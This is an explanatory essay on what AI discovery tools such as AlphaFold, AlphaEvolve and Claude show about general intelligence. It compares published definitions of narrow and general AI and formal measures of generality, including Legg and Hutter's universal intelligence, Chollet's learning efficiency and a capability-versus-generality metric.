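# Narrow and General Intelligence: What AI Discovery Tools Show About General Reasoning

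## What are narrow AI, general AI and AI discovery tools?

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that is competent in only one task or domain. A domain, such as protein structure or number theory, is a set of tasks that share subject matter, kinds of data and standards of success. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is competent across a wide range of cognitive tasks, usually measured against humans. Authors draw the line between the two in different places. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, called AI narrow when it performs a specific function that once needed human intelligence. The distinction has become harder to apply because highly specialised programs and ordinary chatbots can now both make discoveries that no person had made.

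AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, is the usual example of a specialised system, and *The myth of the monolith* (Kerry and Mishra, 2025) uses it to illustrate narrow AI. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) notes that a laboratory needs months to years to determine a single structure. In 2020, 97 research groups took part in a blind test of prediction methods. AlphaFold rivalled laboratory accuracy on about two-thirds of the targets, and another group beat it on only four, according to *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021). No person predicts structures that well, but AlphaFold cannot do anything else, such as read or write a letter.

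Chatbots are general-purpose tools that can also be used for discovery. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing account for nearly 80% of conversations with OpenAI's chatbot, and that writing is its main use at work. Anthropic's Claude is a similar product. Yet in July 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used a Claude model to refute the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomials, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026). Four months later he released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, which news outlets covered under headlines such as The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math's greatest riddle* (2026).

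Much of what makes Claude look general is its ability to write letters, which it had before it helped with any theorem. Its help with the theorem therefore may not reveal much more about general intelligence than AlphaFold's feat does. Judging whether the theorem adds any evidence that Claude is general is harder, and requires a few technical ideas.

### The working vocabulary

A *model* is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers instead of on rules written by a programmer. Training sets those numbers using examples, called the *training data*. AlphaFold learned mainly from protein structures that laboratories had already worked out and deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Nearly all current models are *neural networks*, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, combines the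 results and passes them on. During training, a procedure compares the network's output with the right answer and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, the network often gives good answers for inputs that were not among the examples. How much an input can differ from the examples and still get a right answer varies a lot, and nobody can determine it from the training procedure.

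A *language model* is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, one fragment at a time. Chatbots have broad abilities because this text covers law, cookery, chemistry and computer code. Developers usually train the model further by *reinforcement learning*, in which the system tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat high-scoring behaviour. This requires a way to score attempts, but nobody has to supply the right answer. In *Introductory Notes*, a short history of AI in science, Manyika (2026) traces reinforcement learning back to a 1951 neural network that simulated a rat in a maze.

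*Search* means going through possible answers and keeping the better ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the puzzle of joining 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a closed loop of four lines. A program can start from a random network, add or remove a line, keep the change if the score improves, and repeat until no small change helps. Mathematicians call this hill-climbing, and its weakness is that it may stop at a network that no small change can improve, even though a better one exists. The program can find a network nobody has seen before without understanding networks, so novelty alone is poor evidence of intelligence.

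Plain search also works less well as the number of possibilities grows. In 1956 a program named Logic Theorist proved 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a founding text of modern logic, by using rules of thumb to decide where to look. According to Manyika, it was clear by the 1970s that general problem-solvers could not handle complex scientific subjects because there were too many combinations, and the field had already begun to move to programs for single domains.

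Any search needs something to score the candidates. A *verifier* is a program that automatically checks or scores a proposed answer, and it is most useful when answers are hard to find but easy to check. Alpöge's refutation of the Jacobian conjecture, which had stood in its current form since 1939, is an example. According to the conjecture, a polynomial function is always reversible if a certain quantity computed from it, the Jacobian determinant, is a constant other than zero. The function that Alpöge posted meets this condition but sends both (0, 2, −16) and (1, −1, 5) to the same point, (0, 2, 0), so it is not reversible. Anyone can confirm by hand in a few minutes that the two points go to the same place.

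Checking proofs requires more elaborate tools. Lean is a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof as correct, after several independent checking programs had accepted it. Experts in Lean and number theory still had to make sure that the formal statement really was the Riemann hypothesis, since a computer can also check a proof of something else. Even a perfect verifier establishes only that an answer is right, so other evidence is needed to show how the system arrived at it.

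No program can check a predicted protein shape in this way, because the answer has to come from a laboratory. Researchers instead compare systems on a *benchmark*, a set of tasks with known answers. CASP, the blind test of 2020, is an unusually careful benchmark. Every two years, its organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved or are about to solve, but have not made public. Competitors must submit their predictions before the structures are released, so no system can have memorised the answers. CASP tests only protein structure prediction, so a high score does not show how well the same system would forecast the weather.

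### Narrow and general, weak and strong

"Narrow" and "general" describe the range of tasks an AI system can attempt, not how well it does them. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, an Aalto University course text, points out that a chess program can outplay every human and still be unable to recognise a face. A chatbot can attempt hundreds of tasks but be unreliable at many of them.

People often use "weak AI" and "strong AI" as synonyms for narrow and general AI, and Kurzweil uses "strong AI" to mean AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The philosopher John Searle, however, introduced the terms to name two views of what a running program is, not two classes of machine. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) defined weak AI as the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, for instance because it lets researchers state and test their hypotheses more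 exactly. He defined strong AI as the view that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" and literally understands things.

Searle's target was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, gets a burnt one and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, the program could answer no, though the story doesn't include that detail. Searle then imagined himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols by shape. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules and hands back symbols. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. Searle argued that since he is doing everything the computer does, the computer understands nothing either, and running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

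A common reply is that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still not know what a single symbol means. Philosophers who think that understanding is just sufficiently sophisticated information processing are unconvinced, and would say that Searle has looked for the understanding in the wrong place. Searle thinks it obvious that having the right inputs and outputs, with the right program between them, could never be all there is to understanding, but his opponents think he needed to prove this.

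The man in the Chinese room gives perfect answers, so Searle's argument sets no limit on what a program can do, in one domain or in many. Schank's program also shows that the distinction between strong and weak AI is independent of the one between narrow and general AI. The program was very narrow, working from a stock of information about restaurants, yet partisans of strong AI claimed that it literally understood. Someone else could just as consistently hold that a machine able to do every human job would have no mind. The dispute about AI discoveries is mostly about the range of tasks a program can do, so people can pursue it without deciding whether Searle is right.

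### Three kinds of discovery tool

A discovery tool is an AI system that people use to find results nobody knew before. These tools differ in how much of the system its builders designed specifically for the task.

Engineers design and train a *purpose-built system* for a single domain. The leading example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's atomic coordinates from its sequence. Jumper and colleagues built knowledge of physics and evolution into the network's design.

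A *combined system* places a general language model inside a search program that scores its proposals. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), language models write computer programs, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each one, and the models build on the higher-scoring programs in the next round.

A *general-purpose model* is trained on broad data and used for many kinds of task. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that such a model had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The company said it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, set it up to search through proof strategies or aimed it at this problem in particular.

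Google DeepMind also calls AlphaEvolve "general-purpose", so the label needs some care. The description is fair compared with AlphaTensor, the company's earlier system, which specialised in algorithms for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). AlphaEvolve has worked on data-centre scheduling, chip circuits and more than 50 open mathematical problems. But somebody has to provide an evaluator each time, and Georgiev and colleagues, who tried the system on 67 problems, write that it is not a general-purpose solver even within mathematics. It suits problems where the aim is to construct an object whose quality can be scored with a number. A chatbot accepts any kind of question, though it won't necessarily answer it well.

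A verifier may also check a general-purpose model's work, as one did with the Riemann proof. In a combined system, the verifier approves the final product, and its scores also guide the search from one round to the next.

### Two questions about any discovery

Asking what a discovery shows about general intelligence combines two separate questions. The first is whether the discovery requires general reasoning, meaning reasoning that works on problems from domains the system was not built or trained for. The second is whether the system that made the discovery is generally capable.

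A task can require different abilities from a machine than from a person. People long regarded chess as a test of planning and deep intelligence, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a machine for playing chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. This distinction can also be misused to dismiss what machines can do. Aalto University's text describes an "AI effect", in which people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, and quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." The remark that a system was "only searching" may be a finding about how it works or an example of the AI effect, and one has to examine the mechanism to know which.

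A system that can do many kinds of tasks can also make a discovery that needs little general reasoning. According to Smithsonian magazine, Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia University, thinks the Jacobian counterexample mostly shows that there are "a lot of polynomials", which people find hard to check on their own. If he is right, the counterexample is weak evidence of general reasoning, however many other things Claude can do. The Erdős result looks like stronger evidence because its proof applied tools from algebraic number theory to a question about points in the plane, where specialists had not expected them to matter.

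OpenAI goes further and argues that a model that can keep a complicated argument coherent and connect distant fields, as this one did in the proof, has abilities that are also useful in biology, engineering and medicine. OpenAI may be right, but it sells the models, and a proof in geometry does not test a prediction about other domains.

To judge whether a discovery required general reasoning, researchers have to reconstruct how the system reached it, including what its training data contained, how much it searched, and how much help it had from people and verifiers. They need to test the system on other tasks to find out whether it is generally capable.

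## How have Kurzweil and others defined narrow AI?

Most people who call an AI system narrow mean that it can do only one kind of thing. Published definitions are more exact, but they don't all classify real systems the same way. A chatbot such as Claude is general under most of them but narrow under at least one.

### Kurzweil's definition

The best-known definition comes from Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005, p. 264), where he describes narrow AI as carrying out "a useful and specific function that once required human intelligence", at least as well as people do. He was answering critics who thought that AI had withered after a commercial bust in the 1980s. Defining narrow AI by its successes suited his reply, which was that thousands of AI programs were already at work in hospitals, banks and factories.

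Kurzweil's definition requires narrow AI to at least match people at its task. MYCIN, a 1970s program that diagnosed infectious diseases using if-then rules, meets this requirement. In 1979 a team of experts compared its diagnoses and treatments with those of doctors and found that it did as well as or better than any of them. A chess program that loses to beginners doesn't meet the requirement, so by Kurzweil's wording it isn't narrow AI, although most people would call it very narrow. Kurzweil did not keep to the requirement himself. His list of examples, "A Narrow AI Sampler", includes translation programs, even though he expected translation to be one of the last fields in which machines would compete with people.

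Whether a function "once required human intelligence" depends on history. A pocket calculator qualifies because arithmetic once took a human mind. AlphaFold is harder to classify because its function can be described in two ways. It qualifies if its function is finding protein structures, which people used to do by laboratory experiment. The case is weaker if its function is predicting structures from amino acid sequences alone, which people could never do reliably.

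Kurzweil's definition depends mostly on the word "specific", but he says little about what makes a function specific. He lists driving a car as a single human ability, though a driver has to see, predict and steer. Someone could also say that a chatbot has a single function, continuing a text. The definition works for chess programs, which nobody disputes are narrow, but it helps little in classifying the systems that people now argue about.

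Kurzweil gave an earlier, more useful description in a 1991 interview, quoted in TechRadar's *What will people do in the year 2050*. He said that programs that played chess, diagnosed a limited range of illnesses or guided missiles to buildings "become idiots again when they go outside their area of expertise". Anyone can test this by giving a system a task outside its area. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that a self-driving car could not make a legal chess move even with the board in full view of its camera, and that the best chess program could not find its way to city hall.

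A narrow system can still handle unexpected situations within its domain. Kurzweil's sampler of narrow AI includes the software of Deep Space One, a NASA probe. In 1999, a stuck switch endangered the probe's mission. The software used a model of the craft's components to devise a plan, and when that plan failed, it devised another that saved the mission.

### How narrow AI was supposed to become strong AI

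Kurzweil thought narrow AI would gradually turn into strong AI. On page 293 he predicted that narrow AI "will continue to become less narrow" as engineers refine their methods, invent new algorithms and combine several methods in one system. He also expected detailed models of the brain to supply new techniques by the late 2020s. The resulting programs would cover broader domains, be more flexible and have several ways of approaching each problem.

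Kurzweil combined methods on a small scale in his own speech-recognition software, which contained several recognisers. Some used rules from language experts, and others were trained on recorded speech. Another program learned each recogniser's strengths and weaknesses and combined their results. Kurzweil believed that the brain works in a similar way, with hundreds of specialised regions, none of which reaches human performance alone. Other authors dispute the idea that AI gradually broadens. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, for example, deny that AI systems can be ranked on a single line from narrow to general.

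Kurzweil used a cartoon he had designed for an earlier book to show where strong AI would begin. In it, a man representing the human race writes signs naming things only people can do. The signs on the wall name tasks that machines still can't do, and those on the floor name tasks they have since mastered. In 1999, "Prove important theorems" was already on the floor, along with playing master chess and recognising faces. Reviewing a film, holding a press conference and translating speech were still on the wall. Kurzweil wrote that strong AI would begin when those three signs came down, because the tasks need a human-level understanding of language. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that human judges could not tell it from a person in a typed conversation.

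By this standard, mathematical discovery was never a sign of strong AI. Kurzweil's examples of narrow AI already included a "robot scientist" that planned and ran its own experiments on yeast, and a program that proved a long-standing conjecture in algebra. He observed that AI had begun with professional skills, such as proving theorems and diagnosing disease, and only gradually moved toward a child's language skills.

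Kurzweil took expert ability seriously when it came with the ability to converse. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum had proposed a test in which a machine and an elite scientist answer questions from an expert judge in each of three fields, such as astrophysics and molecular biology. The judge can pose problems and ask for explanations and theories. Kurzweil thought that the early theorem-provers would fail this test, even though they could produce an expert's result, because they couldn't use language or consider their subject from different perspectives.

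### Reprogramming as the sign of narrowness

Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who popularised the term AGI, also hoped to see machines with general intelligence, but disliked Kurzweil's name for them. He replied to Kurzweil's book in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). According to Proulx's (2007) summary of the paper, Goertzel preferred "AGI" to "strong AI" because Searle had already given "strong AI" another meaning. He also avoided "human-level AI" because human minds may not be the smartest possible and the human level is hard to define.

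Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, surveyed the researchers who had returned to the field's original aim of building general intelligence. He considers a system narrow if even a slight change in its context or task generally forces people to reprogram or reconfigure it. Humans can usually adjust to such changes by themselves. Deep Blue is narrow by this criterion because IBM's engineers would have had to rebuild much of it before it could play draughts.

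The criterion avoids the problem of counting functions, but whether a system counts as narrow depends on which change one picks. Deep Space One's software handled a stuck switch without help, but engineers would have had to write a new model of the components for it to fly a different spacecraft.

Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, define narrow AI more conventionally, as programs that show intelligence in one specialised area. Their examples include chess, medical diagnosis and theorem-proving. They add that some programs of the time were good at verifying theorems in particular kinds of logic, but none was good at logical and mathematical reasoning in general. A system could therefore become much less narrow while still working only on mathematics.

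They expect an AGI to do more than perform a wide range of tasks. It should solve problems without being restricted to a particular domain, in the sense that a person can, and combine this general ability with any special skills it has. It should also learn from its surroundings and from teachers, and improve at new types of problems with experience. Having special skills doesn't disqualify a system, because human intelligence is "not all that general" either. For example, most people are poor at estimating probabilities in the abstract but do much better when the same problem involves a familiar social situation.

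### Separate scales for performance and generality

Kurzweil's definition combines how well a system performs with how specific its function is. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated the two in *Levels of AGI* (2024). They class a system as narrow if it handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and as general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They grade performance separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, summarise the grades: "emerging" systems are comparable to unskilled humans, "competent" ones reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" ones the 90th and "virtuoso" ones the 99th, and "superhuman" ones outperform all humans. A general system must meet the standard for a grade on most tasks to receive it.

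This scheme classifies AlphaFold as superhuman narrow AI and the chatbots of 2023 as emerging AGI. It also counts a bad chess program as narrow AI, with a low grade, while Kurzweil's definition excludes it.

The scales for performance and generality are not fully independent. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level of performance, so the range shrinks as the level rises. A chatbot that writes passable letters, recipes and legal summaries is very broad if the standard is an unskilled person, and less broad if the standard is a good lawyer. A general system's grade depends on its performance on most tasks, so one spectacular result does little to raise it. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, for example, puts Claude far beyond the 99th percentile on only one task.

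Kasirzadeh and Gabriel thought that a two-way split between narrow and general told regulators too little, since a fault in a highly specialised system tends to stay in one sector, while a general one can spread risks across many. They proposed five degrees of generality, above a zero for systems that can do nothing:

- G.1: the system masters one task, such as a single game, and cannot transfer its ability even to closely related domains.
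- G.2: it masters a set of closely related tasks that share a structure and a type of objective, such as board games.
- G.3: it works successfully across domains that call on different abilities, for example linguistic, logical and creative ones.
- G.4: it does so across the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: it can perform every human cognitive task.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel placed AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, at G.1 and Waymo's self-driving cars at G.2, because driving involves several related tasks. They placed two chatbots, ChatGPT-3.5 from 2022 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, at G.3. Only Claude could operate software tools, but they recorded that difference on their separate scales for autonomy, effect on the world and complexity of goals.

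This ladder makes finer distinctions than the narrow–general split, but the word "mastery" makes performance part of the definition again. It has no obvious place for a program that plays twenty board games badly.

### Who does the adapting?

In the independent monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) rejects defining narrow AI by its range of tasks. A modern language model translates, summarises, writes code and does hundreds of other things, so Kriuk argues that calling it narrow because it "only does language" makes the idea of a single domain meaningless. He still concludes that such models are mostly narrow, but for a different reason.

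Kriuk calls a system narrow if, when its circumstances call for different behaviour, a person has to produce that behaviour by working on the system from outside, rather than the system producing it by changing itself. An image classifier that engineers must retrain for every new kind of picture is narrow in this sense. Kriuk says the same of a language model whose users must write new prompts, whose developers must train it further on specialised examples, or whose engineers must choose which documents to feed it. He writes of this work that "the human has been moved, not removed".

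Narrowness in this sense comes in degrees, so a system that needs a hundred human interventions is narrower than one that needs ten. It is also independent of ability. Kriuk grants that large models have succeeded triumphantly at covering many tasks, but he argues that they have not changed their own structure to suit a problem. A language model, in his example, remains a language model even when a simple decision tree would solve the problem better.

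This resembles Goertzel's criterion, but Kriuk goes much further, holding that every AI system in large-scale use is narrow, including the largest language models. His definition is therefore little help in distinguishing AlphaFold from Claude, even though Claude can do far more kinds of tasks. It is more useful for drawing attention to how much preparation people did before a system succeeded, which is easy to miss in a report that covers only the discovery.

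### The legal test in the European Union

Whether an AI model counts as general has legal consequences for companies that sell AI in the European Union. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of a variety of other products. The Act does not state how many tasks make a wide range. Providers of such models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training content, among other duties.

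In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a more practical test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. But a model that only transcribes speech does not count, even if its training exceeded the threshold, because its range of tasks is too small.

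The rule uses training compute as a stand-in for generality, partly because a company can estimate it before anyone has tried the model on hundreds of tasks. One odd result is that a large image generator normally counts as general-purpose because people can use pictures for so many things, whereas Morris and colleagues classed image generators as narrow.

### Five systems compared

Five systems show where the definitions differ: Deep Blue, AlphaFold, AlphaEvolve, AlphaZero and a current general-purpose model such as Claude. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself, starting with only the rules.

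Morris and colleagues graded the first three entries themselves, and Kriuk names chess engines, protein-folding programs and large language models as narrow. Most of the other entries come from applying a definition to what the system does, so they are debatable.

| System | Kurzweil | Goertzel | Morris and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Kriuk | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Narrow | Narrow | Virtuoso narrow | G.1 | Narrow | Not general-purpose |
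| AlphaFold | Narrow, if finding structures is the function | Narrow | Superhuman narrow | G.1 | Narrow | Not general-purpose |
| AlphaZero | Narrow | Narrow, though a new game needs retraining and no redesign | Superhuman narrow | G.2 as a method, G.1 as a trained network | Narrow, but less so than Deep Blue | Not general-purpose |
| AlphaEvolve | Unclear | Partly narrow, since each problem needs a new evaluator | Probably narrow | G.2 or G.3 | Partly narrow | The language models inside it are general-purpose |
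| Current general-purpose model | Not narrow, and strong AI if its language is at human level | Not narrow for most written tasks | General, with a grade that depends on most tasks | At least G.3 | Mostly narrow | General-purpose |

The definitions class Deep Blue as narrow AI and, setting aside Kurzweil's awkward clause about human intelligence, AlphaFold as well. Each system does one job, and engineers would have to do a great deal of work before it could do another.

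AlphaZero's level of generality depends on whether the name refers to the learning method or to a trained network. Google DeepMind used one method for all three games but trained a separate network for each. The method covers a family of board games, which is almost exactly how Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe G.2. The network that plays chess can't play Go, so it belongs at G.1. Any claim that an AI "can learn" many things is ambiguous in the same way, because it could describe a method that people can train for many tasks or a trained system that can already do them.

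The definitions classify AlphaEvolve differently because its problems differ in subject but share a form. They range from chip circuits to pure mathematics, and each needs a solution that an evaluator can score. Judged by subject matter, this is several domains and therefore G.3, but judged by structure and type of objective, it is one family of tasks and therefore G.2. The second reading seems better because the shared form also limits what the system can do, since it can't work on a question for which nobody can write an evaluator. Goertzel's criterion supports this reading because a person must supply a new evaluator each time the problem changes.

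EU law classifies models, so it doesn't have to settle whether a system like AlphaEvolve is narrow or general. AlphaEvolve is built around Google's language models, which are general-purpose regardless of what anyone builds with them.

### Are language models narrow?

The largest disagreement in the table is over current general-purpose models, and it concerns whether writing a prompt is more like reprogramming a machine or giving an employee an assignment. Kriuk does not dispute how many tasks these models can do, so a longer list of tasks would not change his mind.

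Ordinary prompting is weak evidence that a model is narrow. Engineers who adapt a chess program to draughts write the new behaviour themselves, whereas a user can ask Claude in one sentence to stop editing a letter and start checking a proof, and the model works out what to do. Lawyers also get instructions from outside when they receive a new case, and people don't call them narrow for that reason. Kriuk's argument is stronger where specialists spend weeks on training examples, document searches and carefully tested instructions before a model becomes reliable at a job, because they then do much of the adaptation.

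Models get more outside help in some uses than in others. OpenAI says the model that settled the Erdős problem had no special preparation for it. If so, people did little to adapt the model to geometry beyond posing the question, and by Kriuk's criterion it was not very narrow in that case. A model that solves a problem only after experts have built a search program around it has a weaker claim to generality.

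A language model differs from an employee in how it retains information. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) distinguishes training, which changes a model's parameters, from the model's responses to instructions and examples, which can vary while the parameters stay the same. Telling a model something does not by itself store it in the parameters, although the surrounding software may save it elsewhere. A lawyer who spends a month on patent cases gets better at them, but the same work does not change a language model with fixed parameters. The model can use notes from that month if a person or program supplies them.

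Pennachin and Goertzel expected an AGI to have several abilities, including lasting improvement with experience. A language model can therefore meet Goertzel's reprogramming criterion for most written tasks and still lack an ability on his list. The most defensible answer is that current models are general in the range of tasks they can take on, but more limited in what they can learn for themselves while doing those tasks. A mathematical discovery can add to that range, but it doesn't show that a model learns from its own work unless working on one problem made the model better at the next.

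## Can generality be defined and measured?

Saying how much more general Claude is than AlphaFold requires a number, or at least a ranking. The Levels of AGI framework grades a system by its performance on most tasks, so the grade depends on which tasks are on the list. Any measure of generality requires choosing which tasks to include and how to weight them, and researchers have made these choices in very different ways.

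### Success in every possible environment

The most ambitious approach is to include every task that a computer could pose. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed psychologists' definitions of intelligence into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it deals with, such as a game or a puzzle. At each step the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, but an intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

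Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum covers all environments a computer could simulate, and each additional bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight.

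There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not weight them all equally. They gave simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Intelligence tests treat 10 as the right answer, and an agent that prefers simple patterns in the same way will tend to score well on this measure.

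Suppose there are only three environments, and their shortest programs are one, two and three bits long. Their weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

| Agent | Reward in the simplest (1/2) | Reward in the middle one (1/4) | Reward in the most complex (1/8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Specialist in the most complex | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Specialist in the simplest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

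The generalist easily outscores the agent that specializes in the most complex environment, which is the kind of result Legg and Hutter wanted. They argue that Deep Blue would have a very low score, because it can do well only at chess and chess is too complex to have much weight. A crude agent that kept a table of which actions had led to rewards would score higher, since it could exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add less than one part in 10³⁰⁰ to a system's score. A discovery in any field of similar complexity would add just as little.

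The specialist in the simplest environment is a harder case, because it scores higher than the generalist while failing at everything else. The full measure includes infinitely many environments but still gives simple ones most of the weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on the few that don't.

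The weights also depend on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. A language designed around the third environment might give it the shortest program and the first environment the longest. The two specialists would then swap scores. Legg and Hutter knew about this problem, but expected switching between simple languages to make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent machines.

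In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how serious the problem is. They proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some choice of language brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Such a language gives nearly all the weight to an environment that cuts off all reward as soon as an agent departs from the favoured behaviour. Leike and Hutter considered these languages unnatural, but they knew of no satisfactory way to define a natural one and concluded that the score is "entirely subjective".

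*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) criticizes the weights for a different reason. It supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the motive for the formula. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge that the definition is hard to turn into a working test because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly in every case. Legg and Hutter had proposed testing agents on a sample of randomly generated environments, which would give an estimate that still depends on the language.

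### How efficiently a system learns

Legg and Hutter's measure depends only on how much reward an agent collects. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that success shows little about intelligence unless we know how the system achieved it.

A strong human chess player must have learned the game, and a person who can learn chess can learn many other things in the same way. Chess skill is therefore evidence of a general ability to learn in humans but not in machines, because a machine's developers can supply the skill without that ability. They can write their own knowledge into the program, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or train it on enormous numbers of examples. Chollet describes both as ways to "buy" skill.

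He illustrates the second way with a program that stores a vast number of video-game situations, each with a good move. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and makes the move saved with it. With enough stored situations, it could master any video game, but it would fail in a situation unlike any it had stored. More data would improve its play but not its ability to learn.

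Legg and Hutter would judge such a program by its results alone. They discuss a similar machine, which passes the Turing test by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, and say they don't care how a system succeeds as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. In practice, no table could be big enough to do that. Fast learners also score higher on their measure because they start collecting reward sooner. But Legg and Hutter still disagree with Chollet in principle about whether intelligence is what a system can do or how it becomes able to do it.

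Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some scope of tasks. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses this as the ratio of the speed at which a system acquires new skills to the amount of experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needed. Chollet also accounts for how much the new tasks differ from anything the system and its developers had prepared for.

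Suppose two programs become equally skilled at an unfamiliar board game, one after 100 practice games and the other after 10 million. If they started with equal knowledge, the one that needed 100 games is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. If its programmers had given it good strategies for that game, however, its quick progress would be much weaker evidence of intelligence.

In Chollet's view, therefore, skill at a single task can't demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range. AlphaFold's accuracy is largely due to its designers and the laboratories that filled the Protein Data Bank. A proof by Claude is harder to judge, because doing so requires knowing how much of the method was already in its training data and how different the problem was from those it had practised on.

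This is also the main weakness of Chollet's definition. Developers can count the words a model was trained on, but identifying which ones helped with a particular theorem is much harder. Comparisons with people have the same problem, since people are born with some knowledge of the world. Chollet tried to keep the comparison fair by designing his ARC puzzles to rely only on basic knowledge that people have from birth or early childhood.

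*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts learning efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the ordinary notion reduces to it. Legg and Hutter earlier asked whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child may adapt faster, but the adult can do much more and makes fewer mistakes. A model that could do every human job but learned new ones slowly might get a modest score under Chollet's definition, yet it would be strange to deny that it was general.

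### Separating capability from generality

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) proposed measuring a system's capability and its generality as separate numbers. In their view, a fully general agent can do every task up to a certain level of difficulty. An agent that can do one task but not another of equal difficulty is to some extent a specialist.

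To calculate the numbers, one first gives every task a difficulty, *h*, and plots the agent's success rate, ψ(*h*), at each level. Capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve. One then calculates a second quantity, M, by multiplying the success rate at each level by the difficulty and adding up the results, so that successes on hard tasks contribute more. The formulas are:

spread = √(2M − Ψ²)

generality = 1 / spread

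Spread is zero when the agent succeeds at every task up to some difficulty and fails at every harder one, and it grows as the successes scatter across difficulties.

Imagine three programs that face tasks with difficulties from 0 to 4. Each succeeds at half of them overall.

| What the program can do | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task up to difficulty 2, and none above | 2 | 0 | Infinite |
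| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Only the tasks above difficulty 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 0.35 |

An average score could not distinguish these programs. Under the new metric, learning harder tasks can make a program less general. If the program in the top row learns to do every task between difficulties 3 and 4, but still none between 2 and 3, its capability rises from 2 to 3 and its generality falls from infinite to about 0.71. In the same way, a model that proves a famous theorem while failing at much easier tasks becomes more capable but less general.

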